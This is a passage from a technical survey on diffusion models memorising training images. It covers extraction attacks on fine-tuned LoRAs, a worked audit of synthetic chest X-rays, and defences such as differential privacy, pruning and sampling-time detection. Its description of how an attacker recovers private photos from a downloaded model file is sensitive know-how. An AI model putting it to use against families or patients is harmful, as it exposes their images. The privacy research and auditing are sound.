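The attacker needs the fine-tuned model's file, as well as the public model and similar training settings to train the comparison LoRAs. The main experiments used 75 or 90 comparison LoRAs, though as few as six gave about 80 per cent accuracy in the middle range. The method can only choose from the set sizes used to train the comparison LoRAs, so it could return 14 for a set of 14 pictures only if the attacker had trained some of them on sets of 14.

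The number of training images is seldom a secret in itself, but FineXtract can use it as the number of groups to look for. Often nobody needs to infer the number, because *lora inspector*, a small program for reading LoRA files, can list it along with the most common training tags and the folder names, if the training software stored them. An owner should remove this information before sharing a file.

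### Defences and what they cost

Wu and colleagues tried two ways of altering the training pictures. Cutout removes a square from each picture, and RandAugment applies random changes such as strong contrast. On the 40 paintings, Cutout reduced the loose matches from 14 to about 3, and RandAugment to about 1. An automatic quality score for the generated pictures fell only from 0.53 to 0.49 with Cutout and 0.48 with RandAugment. However, the model had also learned to reproduce the missing squares and harsh contrast, and the researchers judged the pictures largely unusable.

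Yao fine-tuned with two differentially private methods, DPDM and DPGM. The table shows how often the face-recognition network identified the person.

| Method | ε | With the trigger word | From the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPDM | 10 | 96% | 74% |
| DPDM | 2 | 91% | 3% |
| DPDM | 0.1 | 88% | 3% |
| DPGM | 10 | 98% | 91% |
| DPGM | 2 | 98% | 91% |
| DPGM | 0.1 | 97% | 71% |

Yao concludes that no existing defence protects the images without ruining the model. With DPDM at ε = 2, the attack fails and the owner's prompts still work, but Yao reports that DPDM's pictures failed to show the right face, even at ε = 10. A separate measure of similarity to the private pictures also fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

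In the last row, either the recognition scores or the stated ε must be wrong. If ε is 0.1 for each image, six images of one person can raise the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.8. A model that would almost never draw this stranger without those images therefore can't draw a recognisable likeness 97 per cent of the time after training on them. This makes the results a poor basis for choosing a privacy setting. No setting can prevent a model that draws someone's face well on request from revealing that face to anyone who finds the right prompt.

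*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for removing memorized details from a finished LoRA without using the training images. The filter splits each correction into separate directions and compares them with the main directions of the public model's weights. The strict version deletes any direction that aligns no better than a random one would, on the theory that these directions hold details of individual pictures. A softer version only weakens poorly aligned directions.

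| LoRA trained on celebrity faces, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Similarity to training image (SSCD) | Visual quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.93 | 5.46 |
| Duplicates removed before training | 0.53 | 5.47 |
| Differentially private training | 0.62 | 5.25 |
| Strict filter | 0.44 | 5.51 |
| Softer filter | 0.52 | 5.67 |

The filter did not reduce measured quality here. It worked less well on SDXL, where the strict version reduced the similarity only from 0.84 to 0.67. Yu and colleagues had also repeated 50 of the pictures 50 times each, because LoRAs memorise fairly weakly under ordinary training. The filter is worth trying, but it does not replace a test, because they did not run FineXtract on the filtered files.

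DSiRe is easier to disrupt. Adding mirror-image copies of the training pictures cut its accuracy in the middle range from 86 to 60 per cent. Salama and colleagues chose this change because it should do little harm to the generated pictures, but they did not measure quality.

### Ten family photographs

Suppose two parents fine-tune Stable Diffusion on ten photographs of their daughter and save the result as a LoRA. While the file stays on their computer, outsiders can't run or examine it unless they break in or get a backup. If the parents post generated pictures, the public can still see the girl's face in them. *IDDM* (2026) covers this case, where the photographs and model stay private but the generated pictures don't. If the parents let relatives send prompts, the relatives have query access and know the trigger word. In the tests above, ordinary guidance on a LoRA recovered at most 1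 per cent of the training images by the strict criterion and 5 per cent by the loose one.

Uploading the file gives everyone who downloads it access to the weights. The public model is already free to download. The upload page would normally give the trigger word, and if it doesn't, an attacker can search for a prompt that works. The attacker can read the number of photographs from the file's metadata or estimate it with DSiRe. FineXtract then needs to generate 500 pictures, which takes about half an hour on a data-centre graphics card.

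FineXtract recovered 1 to 4 per cent of a LoRA's training images by a strict standard for a match, and 5 to 18 per cent by a looser one. With ten photographs, the most likely result is no strict match and perhaps one or two loose ones. If the parents had used full fine-tuning, they could have expected up to two or three strict matches. A near-copy can also show whatever else was in the photograph, such as a school badge or the front of the house.

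Other harms don't depend on extraction. Anyone with the file and a working prompt can generate images of the girl in any scene, and someone who already has one of the photographs can test whether it was in the training set. Even if the parents delete the upload, people who have already downloaded the file could use better attacks on it in future.

The parents can run FineXtract before they decide. They can skip the clustering and compare all 500 pictures directly with the ten originals. If a copy turns up, they can retrain with fewer steps and test again. If none does, the photographs are probably safe from this attack, but the file will still produce their daughter's face for anyone who downloads it.

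## Auditing a model trained on patient scans

Hospitals have strong reasons to keep an image generator in-house, because a scan can identify a patient and reveal a diagnosis. But hospitals often train these models to share the synthetic scans with others, and those scans can leak patient data even if the model never leaves the building. An audit therefore has to cover both the model and the images it makes.

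### Why hospitals want synthetic scans

Medical AI needs large collections of labelled scans, which are expensive to produce and hard to share under privacy rules. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-Aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) point out that federated training requires every hospital to run its own infrastructure for each project, whereas anyone can download a synthetic dataset. In their tests, a program trained only on synthetic CT slices to spot blocked lung arteries scored an AUC of 0.862 on real scans, compared with 0.872 for one trained on real slices.

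Researchers expected synthetic scans to protect patients because a generated scan does not belong to any particular person. *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models for 3D medical image generation* (2023) lists anonymisation among the possible uses and reports that training worked well with only about 1,000 imaging studies. Models memorise collections that small more easily than larger ones.

### How much the models memorised

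In *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis*, Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues (2023) trained that same model on two collections: 242 small blocks cut from heart CT scans around deposits in the arteries, and 904 knee MRI scans. For each collection, they generated about four times as many scans as it held, then found the generated scan closest to each training scan. Two people looked at every heart CT pair and agreed that 59 per cent were copies, counting flipped or rotated versions as copies.

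For the knees, they inspected only 150 randomly chosen pairs and judged 33 per cent to be copies. Later papers often state that the model leaked 33 per cent of the training set. That is a fair estimate because each pair belonged to a different training scan, but with so small a sample, the plausible range is roughly 26 to 41 per cent.

A larger study by many of the same researchers, *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2024), covered four collections of scans and replaced most of the visual inspection with a program. They trained a network to summarise each scan as a short list of numbers, giving similar lists to a scan and its altered versions, and different lists to different scans. They then paired each training scan with the most similar held-out scan and set the cut-off at the similarity that only 5 per cent of these pairs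 exceeded. A training scan counted as memorised if its similarity to any generated scan was above this cut-off.

They generated as many scans as each training set contained. The two figures in a cell are for two different diffusion models.

| Collection | Training scans | Training scans memorised | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT blocks | 242 | 44% / 41% | 92% / 83% |
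| Knee MRI | 904 | 40% / 48% | 76% / 87% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 25% / 31% | 37% / 51% |
| Chest X-ray | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

Researchers find a larger share of the training scans memorised when they generate more scans. With the brain MRI model, that share rose from 21 to 50 per cent when they generated 2,000 scans instead of 500, while the share of copies in the output stayed at about 49 per cent. This may partly explain why the first study found more memorisation in the heart CT collection. A hospital that publishes a second batch of synthetic scans will therefore probably expose patients whom the first batch did not.

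False alarms also rise with the number of images generated. Dar and colleagues ran the same check on X-rays that the model had never seen, so every match was a coincidence. The check flagged 3.8 per cent of these X-rays with 5,000 generated images, 5.9 per cent with 10,000 and 9.5 per cent with 20,000. The table is based on 10,000 generated images, so chance explains only a small part of the 33 per cent.

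Two radiologists graded a sample of 50 detected X-ray copies, and each rejected six. They classed most of the others as copies with small differences, such as missing blood vessels. The boundary between exact and slightly altered copies was less clear. Of 25 detected brain copies, one radiologist called none exact and the other called 12 exact.

The paper's summary describes latent diffusion models as more prone to memorisation than other generators, but its figures are mixed. An autoregressive model memorised more of all three 3D collections than the latent diffusion model did, including 58 per cent of the knee scans. On X-rays, a GAN made images of reasonable quality, and the check flagged only 3.2 per cent of the training images as memorised, a share that false alarms could explain. A hospital that needs only X-rays could reasonably try a GAN first.

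### Measuring similarity between scans

Brain scans of different people share the same layout but differ in details that can identify a person, such as the folds of the surface or the edge of a lesion. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that matched brain MRI scans to individuals with 100 per cent accuracy. Someone who already has one scan of a patient could use it to find a copy in a public synthetic dataset.

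General-purpose measures such as SSCD largely ignore these details. An SSCD-based test with cut-offs designed for ordinary photographs labelled nearly every pair of brain scans as exact copies, although more than two thirds of the pairs were unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a pixel measure, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. This makes it sensitive to anatomy, but it fails if one scan is slightly turned or shifted.

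DeepSSIM, which Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, combines the two approaches. For each training pair, the program first aligns the synthetic scan with the real one and calculates their SSIM. It then flips, rotates or changes the contrast of both scans at random, and a network turns each into a list of 256 numbers, v. Training minimises

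L = (cos(v₁, v₂) − SSIM)²

where cos measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The network thus learns to estimate how similar two scans would look after alignment, without having to align them.

DeepSSIM++, the September 2026 version, adds more kinds of distortion and uses both fine and coarse image features. It classifies a pair as unrelated if the score is 0.76 or less, an exact duplicate if it is 0.92 or more, and a near-duplicate if it is in between. A near-duplicate shows recognisably the same anatomy with some local differences. For the test, three experts labelled 8,780 pairs of real and synthetic brain slices, and almost always agreed. The table gives each method's F1 score out of 100, averaged over the three categories. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

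| Measure | Aligned scans | Flipped, rotated or altered scans |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 94 | 30 |
| Pixel distance | 82 | 31 |
| SSCD | 66 | 42 |
| Contrastive network of Dar and colleagues | 29 | 29 |
| DeepSSIM | 68 | 67 |
| DeepSSIM++ | 85 | 81 |

DeepSSIM had scored about 81 on its creators' earlier test, which used different labels. DeepSSIM++ is also less accurate on exact duplicates than its average suggests. It correctly classified only 69 per cent of them with aligned scans and 58 per cent with altered ones. It probably labelled many of the others as near-duplicates, so an auditor should treat both categories as warnings. Based on the published figures, this would catch about 91 per cent of all related pairs and wrongly flag 2 to 3 per cent of unrelated ones.

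The network of Dar and colleagues scored low partly because it has no near-duplicate category, which limits its score to 67. But it also found under 2 per cent of the exact duplicates, whereas it found 81 to 100 per cent of the copies in its creators' own checks. The two teams used different scans and definitions, and Scardace and colleagues had to retrain the network. If the network does miss copies, the shares in the earlier table are too low. An auditor should therefore test any detector on the hospital's own scans.

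DeepSSIM++ compared about 200 million pairs in around five seconds on a workstation with a single consumer graphics card. SSIM took about 90 minutes on a graphics card and nearly 48 hours in its ordinary form. Most of the effort goes into preparation, because a new kind of scan requires retraining the network and resetting the cut-offs. Scardace and colleagues did this for chest X-rays with the original DeepSSIM and reached an F1 score of about 77. Both versions compare flat images, so a hospital with 3D scans would have to compare them slice by slice or adapt the network.

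### Planting a mark and looking for it

A similarity check can't show what happens to a rare feature, such as an unusual implant. In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) tested this by adding artificial marks to a few training images. Some were grey discs, and others were realistic objects, such as medical equipment copied from another X-ray. After training, one program checked the generated images for the mark, and another checked whether the rest of the image was a copy.

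If a model reproduced every training image equally often, a mark on one of n training images would appear about N/n times among N generated images. For a model trained on 875 chest X-rays, that would be about 34 times in 30,000 generated images, but the model produced 47 copies of the marked X-ray. When trained on 3,500 X-rays, it produced one copy, compared with an expected count of about nine. With 7,001 or more, it produced none.

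Ideally, the mark would appear on an invented patient, but this rarely happened. Models tended either to leave out the mark or to reproduce the whole image that carried it. A hospital that finds no copies should therefore also check that its synthetic data still includes rare conditions.

In a second experiment, Dombrowski and Kainz attached marks to images with either very common or very unusual conditioning. For class labels, they measured rarity by surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the share of training images with that label. The rarest label covered 114 of 38,493 X-rays, which gives a surprisal of 8.4 bits. The most common covered about a third, which gives 1.5 bits. They repeated each mark on 1, 5, 10 or 20 images.

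| Conditioning | 1 image | 5 images | 10 images | 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual report text | 0 | 55 (47) | 111 (108) | 195 (180) |
| Common report text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare class label | 0 | 0 | 1 (1) | 38 (22) |
| Common class label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1) |
| Expected if the model sampled evenly | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |

The first number in each cell is how many generated images had the mark, and the number in brackets is how many of those were copies of a whole training image. With unusual report text, the model reproduced the marks about as often as they occurred in training, and 93 per cent of the images with a mark were copies. With common text, even a mark on 20 X-rays did not appear in the generated images.

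Dombrowski and Kainz take the first column as good news because no model reproduced a mark that occurred only once. That holds for a collection of 38,000 images, but their own model trained on 875 X-rays reproduced such a mark 47 times. The marks also only stand in for real features, and the text and class-label models had different designs, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

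They also measured what a model retains with a test that doesn't require it to generate a copy unprompted. The tester adds noise to the marked image, has the model denoise it, and records the highest noise level, t′, at which the model still recovers the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, t′ was 0.75 for the model trained on 875 X-rays and 0.72 for the model trained on 7,001. Ordinary sampling had found 47 copies from the first model and none from the second. Someone who controls the denoising process and already has a noised version of a scan might therefore recover the original from a model that never produced a copy in ordinary sampling. A low t′ suggests that the image is safe but doesn't prove it.

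### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays from 5,000 patients and wants to publish up to 20,000 synthetic ones.

1. **Hold out patients.** Before training, the hospital sets aside 1,000 random patients and divides them into two groups, each with 1,000 X-rays. It trains on the other 8,000 X-rays. The split must be by patient. If a held-out patient had another X-ray in the training set, a copy of that X-ray could look like a chance match, which would push the cut-off up and hide real copies.

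2. **Plant a mark.** It adds a small, harmless shape to 20 training X-rays with unusual captions. If the model sampled evenly, about 50 of the 20,000 generated images would show the mark. If none do, the model may have forgotten the mark or the detector may be missing it, so the hospital first tries the detector on marked X-rays that it kept out of training. It discards any generated image that shows the mark.

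3. **Generate and score.** It generates 20,000 images with the settings it plans to use for publication. It then finds the closest one to each of the 10,000 real X-rays. That makes 200 million comparisons, which take seconds with a network like DeepSSIM++.

4. **Set the cut-off.** The model never saw the held-out X-rays, so their matches show how similar two chests can be by chance. The hospital picks the score that only 10 of the first 1,000 exceed and checks it on the second group. Because every X-ray faces the same 20,000 images, the false-alarm rate also applies to the training set.

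| Group | X-rays | Above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Held out, used to set the cut-off | 1,000 | 10 |
| Held out, used to check it | 1,000 | 12 |
| Training | 8,000 | 480 |

A false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent would produce about 96 of the 480 matches, leaving about 384 likely copies. Because the rate is based on only twelve false alarms, it is imprecise, and the number of copies could plausibly be anywhere from 310 to 430. This count also leaves out copies that the network scored too low to count as matches.

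5. **Inspect by eye.** Two radiologists look at the 480 pairs, mixed with pairs from the held-out groups so that they don't know which ones are suspect. They agree beforehand that a copy with a few missing vessels still counts, because it may still identify the patient. Suppose they confirm 380 copies, from 250 patients. They also look at 200 of the 1,000 training X-rays that scored just below the cut-off and find six more copies. That suggests about 30 in the whole band.

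6. **Remove the copies.** One training X-ray can have many copies, so the hospital now searches in the other direction and finds the closest training X-ray to each generated image. It uses a lower cut-off than before, since a false alarm costs only a synthetic image while a miss could expose a patient. Suppose this removes 4,000 images and leaves 16,000. The radiologists check 300 of these at random and find no copies. The hospital can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the remaining images are copies, but 1 per cent of 16,000 is still 160 images. To lower that limit to about 16, they would have to check 3,000 images without finding a copy.

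### Releasing the images or the model

The hospital can inspect a fixed set of images before it publishes them, and nobody can use that set to make the model generate more. The remaining risk is that the checks may have missed some copies. If the hospital decides that 160 possible copies are too many, it can pay for more inspection or publish fewer images.

Average risk is a poor guide to this decision. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers attacked medical AI models built on seven kinds of patient data and measured the risk to each individual. According to Imperial College London, whose researchers took part, standard privacy tests can overlook serious risks to individual patients, particularly those from underrepresented groups. The hospital should therefore count patients as well as images,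 and look separately at patients who have rare conditions or whose images have unusual captions.

A filter can also work during generation. Thalhammer and colleagues summarise each real CT slice as a list of 512 numbers, then create new lists by adding a little random variation to real ones. They reject any new list that is too close to a real one and turn the rest into images. A later search of 38,000 synthetic slices found no direct copies. Because each new list starts from a real one, much of the protection depends on where they set the rejection threshold. They call the result "privacy-aware" but don't claim a formal guarantee.

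Neither kind of filter protects a released model, because anyone with the model file can generate images without the filter. Before releasing a model, the hospital would need to run the attacks that weight access allows and measure t′ for the patients most at risk. Dombrowski and Kainz recommend choosing such a subset because testing each noise level takes 16 denoising runs per image. The hospital in the example already knows its model can reproduce X-rays of at least 250 patients, so it should not release this model. It could reasonably publish the filtered images after further inspection. If it lets staff or partners generate new images on its own machines, it has to check every image before the image leaves those machines, including images from prompts not tried in the audit.

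## Reducing what the model memorises

A hospital whose model reproduces patients' X-rays can clean up the training images and retrain the model, alter the finished model, or add a safeguard to the program that runs it. The first two options change the model's weights, so they apply to every copy of the new model file, while a safeguard in the program works only on people who have to use that program.

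### Changing the data and the training

Removing duplicates is the obvious first step. Carlini and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, using a program that scores how alike two pictures are. They removed 5,275 of the 50,000 pictures, retrained the model and generated about a million images. The number of training pictures they could find in the output fell by 23 per cent, from 1,280 to 986. They expect a larger effect on big web collections, and the fivefold drop reported for Stable Diffusion 3 supports this. But most pictures in a private archive occur only once, and removing duplicates does little to protect those.

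Collecting more pictures and stopping training earlier both help, because a model starts producing good images before it starts copying its training images. Early stopping only postpones memorisation, as Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025) point out in *Beyond Memorization*, but that is enough if training ends there. Someone with the model file could continue the training, though without the private pictures. The *Shake to Leak* results suggest that even fine-tuning a model on its own output can expose some of its training images.

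Captions should contain no names or patient numbers, and their wording should vary. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-Model Defense*, found that their protection against membership inference failed on models with captions until they also varied the training captions. They split the collection in two and train a separate model on each half. A third model, the student, then learns from these two teachers. For each picture, its teacher is the model that never saw that picture:

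L = ‖f_teacher(xₜ, t) − f(xₜ, t)‖²

The true noise no longer appears in the loss, so the student can't lower its loss by fitting a picture better than a model that has never seen it. In tests by Tran and colleagues, the student resisted both attackers with full access and those with only the output. The owner still has to delete the teachers or restrict access to them. A variant that needs less training skips the student and alternates between the two teachers during denoising, but they propose it only against black-box attacks. An attacker with both files could test each model separately, and each has trained on a smaller collection, which is easier to memorise.

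None of this stops a model from drawing a recognisable person. Suppose 1 per cent of the training pictures show a certain man, and the model's output matches the training mix to within half a percentage point. Each generated picture then has at least a 0.5 per cent chance of showing him, and a batch of 1,000 will include him with a probability above 99 per cent. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz use this argument to motivate selective learning, which blocks a chosen feature during training. They compute one gradient, g, for the caption the model should learn and another, h, for a caption that describes the forbidden feature. (A gradient is the list of weight changes that would alter the loss fastest.) They then remove the part of g that points along h:

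g′ = g − (⟨g, h⟩ / ‖h‖²) · h

With two weights, g = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0) give g′ = (0, 4), which is then rescaled to the original length of g, giving (0, 5). In the paper's example, a model fine-tuned on one picture of the film character Kung Fu Panda, with a description of his clothes and markings forbidden, drew a generic panda doing kung fu.

An extremely small training step of this kind provably does not improve the model on the forbidden caption. The steps used in practice are larger, and the proof covers only features that somebody has described. An owner could use the method for a logo or a tattoo, but could hardly describe everything that might identify someone in 10,000 photographs.

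### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits the influence of every picture, so nobody has to decide in advance what is sensitive. The usual method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each training step works as follows, in the version that Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *From Easy to Hard++*:

1. **Draw a batch.** Each picture joins with the same small probability q, independently of the others.
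2. **Clip.** The program computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each picture in the batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. **Add noise.** It sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise and divides by the expected batch size B:

   (1/B) · ( Σᵢ min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ + σC · z )

z is an independent random value for every weight, and σ sets the strength of the noise.
4. **Account for the total privacy cost.** Every training step adds to it. The owner usually fixes the number of steps, q and the target ε, then searches for a σ that keeps the total within the target.

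The noise goes into the weight updates, whereas some schemes for joint training add it to the pictures before these reach a shared server.

Image quality suffers because the added noise can be larger than the average gradient. With C = 1, σ = 1 and a batch size of B = 1,000, one picture can move the average gradient by at most 0.001, and each weight receives noise of about the same size. Added up over a network of 3.8 million weights, the noise has a total length of about 2, while the average gradient has a length of at most 1. With a billion weights, roughly the size of Stable Diffusion, the noise has a length of about 32. Training can still succeed because the noise changes direction at every step and partly cancels out. Larger batches also help because the noise is divided by B.

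Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that training with differential privacy on CIFAR-10 diverged every time, even with ε around 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. Any meaningful amount of clipping or noise was enough on its own to make training fail. The problem persisted in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025), where a model trained with differential privacy on animal faces at ε = 8 produced nothing that looked like an animal face.

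### Image quality at a given ε

Recent methods do better by training the model on easier images first. FETA-Pro, the method in *From Easy to Hard++*, averages random groups of private pictures and adds noise to the averages. It trains the model on these blurry images, then on images that match noisy statistics of the collection's textures, and finally on the real pictures with DP-SGD. All three stages count towards ε.

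Other methods begin with a public model or public pictures. DP-LDM, from 2024, trains a latent diffusion model on public data and fine-tunes only its attention layers with differential privacy. DP-API, from 2023, uses a public model to generate images, selects those closest to the private collection through a noisy comparison, and generates variations on them, without any training on the private pictures. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (Cheng, Kim and Park, 2026) still lists these two with the best scores on CIFAR-10. The table gives FID, where lower is better. Ordinary diffusion models reach about 3 on CIFAR-10.

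| Method | Public starting point | ε | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | Camelyon (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FETA-Pro | None | 1 | 120.4 | 48.0 | 31.0 |
| FETA-Pro | None | 10 | 69.0 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| DP-SAPF | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 10 | 24.6 | – | – |
| DP-LDM | Public pictures | 10 | 8.4 | 14.3 | – |
| DP-API | Public model | 0.67 | 7.9 | – | – |

The studies use different networks and settings, so small differences between their results mean little. The CIFAR-10 results also overstate how well methods that use public data work in general, because public collections contain many pictures of cats, ships and lorries. *From Easy to Hard++* warns that these methods perform badly when no public collection resembles the private one, which is a common problem with medical scans. On the medical images, a classifier trained only on FETA-Pro's output was right 84 per cent of the time at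 either ε. But that collection had about 300,000 training images, so a hospital with 10,000 scans should expect lower accuracy.

Private fine-tuning of a large public model can also produce very poor images. In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, with LoRA on all the attention layers. The FID was 384, and a classifier trained on the output scored 13 per cent, when guessing would score 10. In some layers the true gradients were so small that the added noise obscured them. The paper's remedy is to measure the gradients once, with noise added, and train only the weight matrices where they are large. This lowered the FID to 24.6 and raised the accuracy to 75 per cent. LoRA without privacy protection reached 12.9 and 82 per cent.

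Leaving out the middle layers by hand worked nearly as well, with an FID of 31.3. But choosing layers by repeatedly checking results on the private pictures is a use of those pictures that is not included in ε. The same applies when an owner tries twenty settings and keeps the best, unless the privacy accounting includes all twenty runs. *DPImageBench* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, also found that high-resolution images remain difficult.

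### What the guarantee leaves out

All three methods that use DP-SGD protect each image separately, so someone who appears in 20 pictures has much weaker protection. The guarantee also covers only the private stage of training. A public model can still leak the pictures its developer trained it on, and *DP-SAPF* acknowledges that these may overlap with the sensitive ones. If a patient's photograph was already in the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, private fine-tuning does not remove it.

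Limiting each picture's influence also does not hide what many pictures have in common. A model trained with such a limit on 50,000 photographs from one clinic may still learn what the clinic's wallpaper looks like.

Cheng and colleagues apply the privacy guarantee to the generated images instead of the weights. Their sampler computes a clipped version of the weighted average that a perfect denoiser would use, so it needs no network trained on private pictures. The noise that sampling adds anyway also serves as privacy noise, and a public model completes the last steps. When every private picture contributed to every step, one recognisable image required an ε of about 200. Using a small random subset for each image reduced the total ε to about 11 for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an FID of 27.1. Smaller subsets improved both privacy and quality, which suggests that the public model does much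 of the generating. The sampler reads the private pictures while it runs, so the owner can release the generated images but not the sampler with its data.

### Catching memorised prompts during generation

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so many defences change how images are generated without changing the model. Some add random words to the prompt. Others weaken the model's attention to the words that trigger a copy, adjust the text vectors, or lower the guidance in the early steps.

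Huang and colleagues combine a detector with a correction. Their detector looks for the abnormally large steps that the sampler takes when guidance amplifies a memorised caption. Let zₜ be the compressed picture at step t, and let δₜ = zₜ − zₜ₊₁ be the change that the step makes. The owner first runs 50 ordinary prompts and records the average size μₜ and the standard deviation σₜ of that change at every step. For a new prompt, the score at step t is

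sₜ = | ‖δₜ‖ − μₜ | / σₜ

and the prompt's overall score is the highest sₜ so far. If ordinary changes at some step average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a change of 13 scores 6. The owner sets the alarm threshold so that it flags 1 per cent of ordinary prompts.

The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 500 memorised and 500 ordinary prompts. The table shows the share of memorised prompts that each detector caught while flagging 1 per cent of the ordinary ones. It lists competing detectors by their first authors' names.

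| Detector | What it measures | One image per prompt | Eight images per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, first three steps | Size of the change in the picture | 92% | 99% |
| Wen, first three steps | Difference the prompt makes to the noise estimate | 92% | 99% |
| Jeon, before denoising | The same, with its curvature | 85% | 99% |
| Ren, all steps | Spread of attention over the words | 62% | 70% |

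The method detects memorisation about as well as the best competing methods. Its main advantage is that it can correct an image without restarting the run. When both δₜ and the model's estimate of the finished picture are abnormally large, the program scales that estimate back to its normal size. In severe cases it also keeps the picture and each change within their normal ranges for the rest of the run. With this correction, no output scored above 0.5 on SSCD, the copy-detection measure. The correction added about 0.01 seconds to a 1.7-second run, while the slowest competing method took 50 seconds per image. The corrected images also had the best FID of the methods compared.

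For a public image service this is a good result. A model trained on a small private collection may be harder to protect this way, because it may have memorised so much that the owner can't find 50 ordinary prompts. The correction is also just a few lines in the sampling program, and Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding DoRI* that anyone who runs the model locally can easily turn such defences off. A service that returns raw noise estimates has the same weakness, since its users can do the denoising themselves.

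### Switching off weights

Pruning is meant to make the repair permanent by deleting the weights responsible for a copy. NeMo finds neurons that react unusually strongly to a memorised caption, tests their effect on the copying one by one, and switches off those that contribute to it. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal passing through it, compares the score with the one for an empty prompt, and deletes the top 1 per cent.

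Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, show that ordinary prompts can still bring out parts of the training pictures after pruning. Their measure, FB-Mem, compares a generated image with a training image first as a whole, then by main subject, then by background, and reports the first match. The distinction matters because copying someone's face is much worse for privacy than copying only the wall behind them. After pruning, full copies became rarer, but partial copies survived, mostly of the main subject.

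They also found that one prompt can lead to many training images. When they generated 20 images per prompt, the images from some prompts matched up to 17 different originals, so a repair aimed at one caption and one picture can miss the rest. Their version of NeMo groups similar prompts and switches off every neuron it found for any prompt in the group. This removed more memorisation, but some exact copies remained.

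Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether the pictures were still in the weights. Their search method, DoRI, starts from the vectors that represent the memorised caption and adjusts them 50 times to lower the model's loss on the original picture. The table shows the share of memorised pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced with an SSCD score above 0.7 at least once in ten attempts.

| Model | With the original caption | After the search |
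|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 98% | – |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |

The search could in principle have found vectors that reproduce any picture, even one the model had not memorised. The researchers checked this by running the search on pictures that the model had not memorised, and it produced almost no copies. Reproducing those pictures took more than 500 adjustments. The result is therefore good evidence that pruning breaks the link from the caption to the picture but leaves the picture in the model.

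The search needs both the weights and the original picture, so the result doesn't show that a stranger could extract it. An attacker without the original would have to find the right vectors some other way, though many such vectors seem to exist. For one picture, the researchers ran the search from 100 random starting points, and every run ended in a copy. Different vectors for the same picture also activated the network about as differently as captions for different pictures did, and the pruning methods picked partly different weights depending on the vector. Memorisation is evidently much less confined to particular weights than pruning assumes. Deleting 10 per cent of the weights with Wanda removed the pictures but badly damaged the model.

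### Training the copies out

Kowalczuk and colleagues propose to retrain the whole network against its own triggers. They first use a pruned model to make stand-ins, which resemble each memorised picture in content and style but differ in detail. During the new training, they keep searching for vectors that still produce the memorised picture, and teach the model to answer them with a stand-in x̃:

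L = ‖ε − f(x̃ₜ, t, trigger)‖² + the usual loss on other pictures

The second term preserves the model's general ability. After five passes, the search could recover 2 per cent of the memorised pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 6 per cent from version 2.0. On version 1.4, FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. SISS, an earlier method for removing individual pictures, left 39 per cent recoverable. Two methods for removing whole concepts, such as an artist's style, left 97 and 98 per cent recoverable. Training only a LoRA did not work, which again suggests that the memorised pictures are spread across the network.

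This is the best repair for a finished model so far, but the researchers tested it with the same kind of search they had trained it to resist. They did not report membership tests or repeated noising and denoising on the repaired model. The owner also has to know which pictures the model has memorised, and any that earlier tests missed stay in the model. For a small private model, removing the affected pictures from the training data and retraining from scratch may be simpler and safer. Neither option helps with copies of the old file that other people already have.

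The FID figures for pruning in the table below come from an earlier version of *Finding Dori*.

| Remedy | Cost in image quality | Under query access | Under weight access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Not measured on CIFAR-10 | Partly: 986 pictures found instead of 1,280 | Partly |
| More pictures, earlier stopping | None if quality has already levelled off | Partly | Partly |
| General or varied captions | Probably less control through detailed prompts | Partly | Partly |
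| Student taught by two half-collection models | Low without captions, higher with them | Yes, in tests | Yes, in tests, if the teachers stay private |
| Selective learning | Low in the published examples | Only for features the owner names | Only for features the owner names |
| Private training from scratch, ε = 10 | High: CIFAR-10 FID of 69 instead of about 3 | Yes, within the limits of ε | The same |
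| Private fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, ε = 10 | Moderate: FID of 24.6 instead of 12.9 | Yes, for the private pictures only | The same |
| Detection and correction while sampling | None measured | Yes, in tests | No |
| Pruning | FID rises from 14.4 to 15.2 (NeMo) or 16.9 (Wanda) | Partly: partial copies survive | No |
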